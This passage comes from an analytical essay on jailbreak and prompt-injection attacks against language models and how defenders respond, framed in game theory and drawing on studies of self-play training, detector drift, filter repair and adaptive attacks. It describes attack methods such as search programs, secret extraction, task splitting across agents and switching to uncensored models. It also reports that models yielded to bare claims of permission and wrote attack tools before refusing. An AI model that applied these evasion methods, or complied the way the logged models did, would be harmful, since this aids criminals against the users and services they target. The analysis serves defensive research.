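Liu and colleagues argue that this did not happen to their models, which also improved on tests with other judges. A model they trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, also did well when WildGuard scored it. Wen and colleagues' results are more worrying. Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o both rated about 25% of the original seven-billion-parameter model's answers to plainly worded harmful requests as harmful. After training with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rate was 1.9% according to Qwen3Guard but 13.4% according to GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's figure includes only answers with the highest possible harm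 score.

The model that Liu and colleagues trained with WildGuard shows a similar gap, with 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o, so exploiting Qwen3Guard's mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The two classifiers may share blind spots, or differences between the test procedures may have contributed. The estimated benefit ranges from roughly halving the harmful answers to removing more than nine-tenths of them.

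Tool use makes it possible to check more reliably whether an attack succeeded. Zhang and colleagues use ordinary code, rather than a model, to inspect the record of tool calls or the final state of files and accounts, so a defender can't earn a reward with a persuasive answer. This works for concrete goals, such as stopping an agent from sending a password to a stranger, but such code can't decide whether an explanation of chemistry is dangerous.

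### Is the trained defender a mixed strategy?

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the trained defender is formally a mixed strategy. In the two-filter game, mixing helps because the defender has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. Here the defender reads the prompt first, so randomness doesn't provide that benefit. By the argument of Wen and colleagues, all the answers an equilibrium defender might give to a given prompt tie for the highest score, so it could always give the same one and do just as well.

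Random word choice can weaken a defender that falls short of equilibrium, because an attacker can resend a prompt until the model gives a harmful answer. Liu et al. and Wen et al. let their models choose words at random during training, but in the main safety tests the models always chose the most probable word. Those tests could miss harmful answers that a publicly deployed model would occasionally give.

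A developer could get a more useful mixed strategy by training several defenders and drawing one at random for each request. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks GPT-Red had developed against one of nine defenders often failed against the others, and this difference makes mixing worthwhile. They used the nine defenders only to train the attacker. The defenders in such a mixture would also have to be about equally strong. Zhang and colleagues already have earlier defenders they could mix in, but attacks got past their self-play defender 25.8% of the time. Using it for even one request in ten would raise the overall attack success rate from the final model's 0.2% to nearly 3%.

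## What attackers of language models do after a defence changes

In self-play training, the attacker has to find a new method whenever the defender learns to resist the old one. People who attack public language models may do the same, but their methods also change for reasons unrelated to the defence.

### Drift and strategic response

A detector gradually gets worse at recognising jailbreaks if it is never updated. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

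Regular retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week the detector labelled the new requests itself, and Piet and colleagues retrained it with them added to its training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the fixed version missed 4.2%. Retraining on correct labels for every request did no better. But the method needs enough correctly labelled data to start with. A detector that began with one week of such data instead of a month, and was retrained only monthly, missed about as many jailbreaks as one that was never retrained.

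The attackers can't have been trying to evade the detector, because Piet and colleagues built it later. They may have been responding to chatbot companies, which were training their models to resist popular jailbreaks. Shifts in which jailbreaks were popular could also explain much of the change. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks in the data by drawing at random from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for jailbreaks. They gave more weight to prompts that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, so when a new prompt became popular on the site, the mix of attacks changed whether or not any developer had done anything.

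Drift is any change in attackers' methods over time. A strategic response is a change that attackers make because of the defence, and detecting one requires a comparison, such as with a similar service whose defence didn't change. Suppose a developer patches attack 1 on one service and leaves a similar one unchanged. If attack 1's share of attempts falls from 60% to 20% on the patched service and from 60% to 45% on the other, 15 percentage points of the fall are ordinary drift and the remaining 25 are probably a response to the patch. The 2023 data don't allow this comparison.

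Retraining a detector on its own labels works only while new attacks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from its training data. Among the attacks that had produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. It would have labelled the rest harmless, and training on those labels could have taught it to keep missing them. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining would have good reason to make a large change of method instead of a small one.

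A second detection method caught more of these attacks. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, replaces the request inside it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers those too. It caught 51% of the first kind of attack and 79% of the second. The method can only start after an attack has succeeded, so it helps the developer find new jailbreaks but does not block their first use.

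### How far a repair reaches

A developer can use one example of an attack to block many others. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this with six types of jailbreak on three models, each protected by a filter. For each type, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks, and the researchers retrained the filter on them. With one observed example of each type, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

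Other kinds of repair worked less well against altered attacks. A filter made of text patterns also blocked most repeats of the observed attacks, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered versions, as David C's warning about lists of forbidden phrases would suggest. The retrained filter improved greatly with more imitations, and modestly further with a more capable model to write them.

A persistent attacker can partly undo a 15-fold reduction in an attack's success rate. If the rate falls from 45% to 3%, an attacker who makes independent attempts still has an even chance of succeeding within 23 of them. The reduction may also be smaller against people who adapt, because Peng and colleagues designed the altered versions themselves to simulate what attackers might do, and did not adjust them to the repaired filter. Someone who could test that filter would look for the versions it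 still missed.

The experiment also assumes that the developer can recognise a jailbreak after the model has answered. If monitoring misses the first few successes, the repair starts late or not at all. The approach therefore suits misuse that needs many answers over days or weeks better than misuse that needs only one.

### Old and new attacks on a repaired model

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether instructions hidden in an e-mail or a calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. To repair this weakness, they paired successful attacks with safe responses and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs.

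A set of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Three search programs then attacked Gemini 2.5 directly. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each program found for stealing a passport number.

| Task and search program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
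| E-mail, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, but the best attack on the calendar task worked nearly as well as before. The training data included the e-mail tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference. Shi and colleagues note that if they had tested only the old attacks, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

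In the two-filter game, a patch makes the attacker switch to the other attack. Here, however, TAP was the most successful program on both tasks before and after the repair, so an attacker could have run it again on the new model. TAP's best attacks took fewer queries to find on Gemini 2.5 (2,160) than on Gemini 2.0 (2,700 and 4,320). These counts are for the best attack each search found, so they don't show how many queries an attacker would need to reach a given success rate. Finding a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

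Shi and colleagues also tried adding a warning after the retrieved text that told the model not to reveal private information. This much simpler measure protected the models better than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. They caution that such a warning could stop a model from sharing data when the user wants it to, and that it may fail in situations more complicated than those they tested. All these figures are for the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

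Old attacks sometimes work better than new ones after a defence changes. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, using attacks that each of the three programs had developed with and without the defence in place. Attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Attacks developed without the defence did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the search confusing feedback without removing the weakness.

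### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, reports attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work, and their success rate was above 90% for most of them. One model that had resisted 98% of a fixed set of injections failed against 96% of adaptive ones. Of four filters, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

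These defences stayed fixed while the attacker searched, so the attacker was the follower in a Stackelberg game. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing and gave the search program each filter's confidence score, which a public service would normally hide. Their results therefore show that successful attacks exist, but give little indication of the resources an ordinary attacker would need to find one. The researchers accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

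More than 500 people took part in a contest to break some of the same defences. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer that tests its repairs only with automated attacks could therefore miss weaknesses that a large community of users would find.

One of the 12 defences relied on secrecy. It runs the model a second time with a hidden harmless request in place of the user's, and treats the tool output as suspicious if the model makes the same tool calls in both runs. An attack program with no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time, because some of the attacks it found happened to work only in the first run. A program with information about how the check worked succeeded 95% of the time. Hiding the check therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still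 succeeded. The hidden request was also fixed. A defence that chose a new check at random for each request might keep more of its advantage after the method became public, but the paper does not test one.

For defences that only add instructions to the prompt, the researchers found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defence. These defences did not change the attacker's best response, so attackers had little reason to behave differently.

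### Trying again and learning from replies

An attacker who makes several attempts may succeed because each one is a new chance, or because earlier replies show what to change. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) separated these two effects. A small language model had up to ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one condition the attacker received the replies, and in the other it received only notice that each attempt had failed. The layered defence in the table marks the user's text as data, reminds the target model of its safety rules and has it reread its answer before releasing it.

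| | One prompt from a fixed list | Ten attempts, replies hidden | Ten attempts, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 70% | 72% |
| Layered defence | 11% | 41% | 48% |

Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. Reading the replies added two points without the defence and seven points with it, and both differences could be due to chance. If this holds more generally, vaguer refusal messages would do little to slow attackers. But a seven-billion-parameter attacker may be poor at learning from its failures, and a stronger one could gain more from the replies.

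The blind attacker's attempts were far from independent. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts 41% of the time, whereas ten independent attempts, each with an 11% chance of success, would do so 69% of the time. This is probably because the model nearly always refused some requests and often answered others.

Tests with fixed prompts can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On a Llama model with 300 harmful requests, a safety reminder let through 8.0% of fixed prompts, and marking the user's text as data let through 7.0%. When the attacker could make ten attempts and read the replies, the rates rose to 16.3% for the reminder and 31.3% for marking. A developer who filled in a payoff table from the fixed prompts would rate the two defences about equally good, even though the adaptive attacker succeeded about twice as often against marking.

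An earlier version of the layered defence shows how attacks can concentrate in a gap. To spare ordinary users, it protected only requests that a classifier had flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues then applied the defence to every request, but the models refused more harmless requests worded to look harmful than they did without any defence. The Qwen model's refusal rate for these requests rose from 9.6% to 19.6%, and the Llama model's rose from 8.0% to 25.6%.

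The study also gives some hints about which defences would be worth mixing. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that an attacker got past the marking defence could also be got past the safety reminder. Choosing randomly between these two defences would probably gain little, although the exact gain depends on whether the same prompt defeats both. Only 7% of the attacks that had defeated a defended Qwen model also worked when Bayoumi and colleagues replayed them once on Llama behind the same defence. Fixed prompts succeeded against the defended Llama model 4% to 8% of the time, so the attacks that had worked on Qwen were hardly more effective there than fixed prompts. Choosing randomly between different models might therefore help more than choosing between different instructions to one model, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test either mixture.

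### How long a persistent attacker needs

An automated attacker can make far more than ten attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an attack program made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, trying to get a model to reveal three secrets in its system prompt. After each round, the program refined its most successful prompts and tried some new approaches. Both sides used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The table shows how many attempts the program made before an almost complete leak.

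| Defence | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's prompt | 390 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 490 |
| Markers around the user's prompt | 840 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 2,470 |
| Security rules before and after the user's prompt | 2,770 |

The figures seem to come from one run per defence, so a second run might change the order. In every case, the program made almost no progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly. The last defence in the table looked strong after 250 attempts, when the program had extracted only fragments of the instructions. So a developer who sees hundreds of failures in a row can't conclude that the attacker is about to give up or has nothing left to try.

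The number of rounds an attacker needed also depended on the model. With no added defence and normal safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached their worst leaks within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300. Each model attacked itself, so Claude could have taken longer partly because it was a weaker attacker or more likely to refuse the task.

The only defence that held was a filter, written in program code, that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. It held in six runs of 5,000 attacks each (the paper gives a total of 15,000, but six such runs make 30,000). This result was almost certain because the scoring, like the filter, looked for exact text. An answer that reworded or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and been scored as no leak. The paper acknowledges this limit. Most of its authors work for a company that sells tools for testing such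 defences.

Another result in the same paper weakens the contrast between code and model. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.1 on a scale where leaking a single secret scores 0.3. By that measure, the combination also kept the secrets for 500 rounds. Checking answers in code still has an advantage when the developer knows exactly which text must not get out.

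### When the attacker can read the repair

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, AI attackers that could read the repaired code, and had the original exploit where one was available, won 115 of 117 rounds. That 98% win rate may overstate how often they got around a repair, because the attacker also won if the repaired program failed to build or stopped working properly. The researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to see what had happened to the patch. In separate tests on the same five software environments, repairs by various AI agents averaged zero in two environments and 0.08 out of 1 in a third, so many defenders in the 117 rounds may never have produced a working repair. Both of the defender's wins came in the environment where repairs had scored highest.

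The experiment also had no rounds in which the attacker couldn't see the change, so it can't show how much reading the repair helped. In one round, though, a test showed that the original exploit had stopped working, the attacker read the new code, and a later attack succeeded.

A second measurement in the same paper is a better guide to incomplete repairs. It covers 524 periods in which the original exploit no longer worked and the researchers had tested at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these, or 18%. Some of the periods fell before the defender had finished the repair, so the rate for finished repairs could be lower. It could also be higher, because the researchers tested only existing exploits.

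These results apply most directly to models and filters that people can download, since the code of a hosted filter stays hidden.

### What criminals' chat logs show

The attackers in these experiments search as hard as their programs allow. Many criminals make much less effort, judging by *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026). For this analysis, Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied records of hackers' conversations with AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

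Cisco Talos found no sophisticated attempts to trick the models. Across models and platforms, the user usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. One model warned a man who ran a bulk e-mail operation that his plan came close to phishing. When he claimed that the recipients were his own former users, the model withdrew its objection without checking.

Cases where a model refused come closest to showing how people react to a defence. One user was building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 Android televisions under his control. When the model began to object, he kept saying he owned the devices. The model kept refusing, but it had already written the basic tool. Another user spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in other people's apps, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. His agent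 then copied a database with more than 1,300 users. A third user, apparently a beginner, sometimes got past a refusal just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty, a programme in which companies pay for reports of flaws.

More skilled attackers planned around refusals from the start. The operators of the Hephaestus toolkit divided their work among many agents so that no single request looked like an attack, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. Like a Stackelberg follower, the operators seem to have taken the defence into account before their first move. Their success suggests that a filter that checks each request separately can miss a harmful project, however often the developer retrains it.

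The logs Cisco Talos describes come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so they probably underrepresent careful attackers. Cisco Talos gives no overall count of attempts, refusals and successes. The logs also don't show whether a developer had recently changed a defence, so they are evidence of how attackers react to refusals, not to patches. Players in the Gandalf experiment were often more persistent than these attackers, but they were playing a game in which a failed prompt had no penalty.

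### Attackers who leave, and attackers who never adapt

The switch to an uncensored model points to an option that the two-filter game leaves out. Suppose a successful answer from a hosted model is worth 100 to an attacker and each attempt costs 5, while an uncensored model gives a poorer answer, worth 30, for nothing. The attacker stays with the hosted model only if

100S − 5 > 30,

so S has to be above 0.35. If a patch cuts S from 0.45 to 0.30, the attacker leaves. The developer sees the attacks stop, but the attacker's expected gain has fallen only from 40 to 30. A developer who measured only its own traffic would overestimate how much harm the patch prevented. The patch still helps, and it helps more when the uncensored alternative is much less capable.

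If many attackers don't adapt at all, a mixed strategy also becomes less attractive. Suppose a share s of attackers know only attack 1, and the rest choose whichever attack works better. If the developer always runs filter A, the average success rate is

0.1s + 0.8(1 − s) = 0.8 − 0.7s.

The mixture limits both groups to a success rate of 45%, so filter A alone is better once s is more than half. At s = 0.8, it lets through 24% of attacks. But using filter A alone relies on the other attackers not learning. If one of the adaptive attackers published attack 2 and everyone copied it, the success rate would rise to 80% until the developer reacted. The choice therefore depends on how quickly methods spread as well as on how many people invent them. The voting website that Piet and colleagues used shows that attackers can spread methods widely without inventing any.

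### The missing test of an equilibrium

None of these studies compares real attackers' choices with an equilibrium or follows a public service that picks its defences at random and keeps the selection secret. The closest evidence comes from artificial settings. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept training attackers against a frozen defender after self-play.

In the two-filter game, when the developer improves filter A against attack 2 and adjusts its mixture, attack 2 should rise from half of all attempts to about 86%. Most people would expect attackers to abandon a method after a patch. A sample of 100 attempts would be enough to distinguish a share of 86% from one of 50%, since the margins of error would be about seven and ten percentage points, respectively.

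Sample size is the smallest of the experiment's difficulties. The developer would have to assign filters at random, keep the assignments secret, sort the attempts into types and know how well each type works against each filter. It would also need a similar service without the patch, to allow for drift. And it would have to leave the new mixture of filters in place long enough for attackers to discover what works, which could mean letting some attacks succeed. Outside researchers can rarely run such an experiment because, as Piet and colleagues point out, privacy restrictions prevent them from testing on providers' traffic.

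The indifference condition gives a second prediction, that all attacks in regular use should succeed about equally often. Testing this requires each attack's popularity and its success rate on the service where people use it. Piet and colleagues estimate popularity from the voting website, but they have no success rates from the services under attack. The success rates from Shi and colleagues are for three search programs, and no attackers were choosing between those programs.
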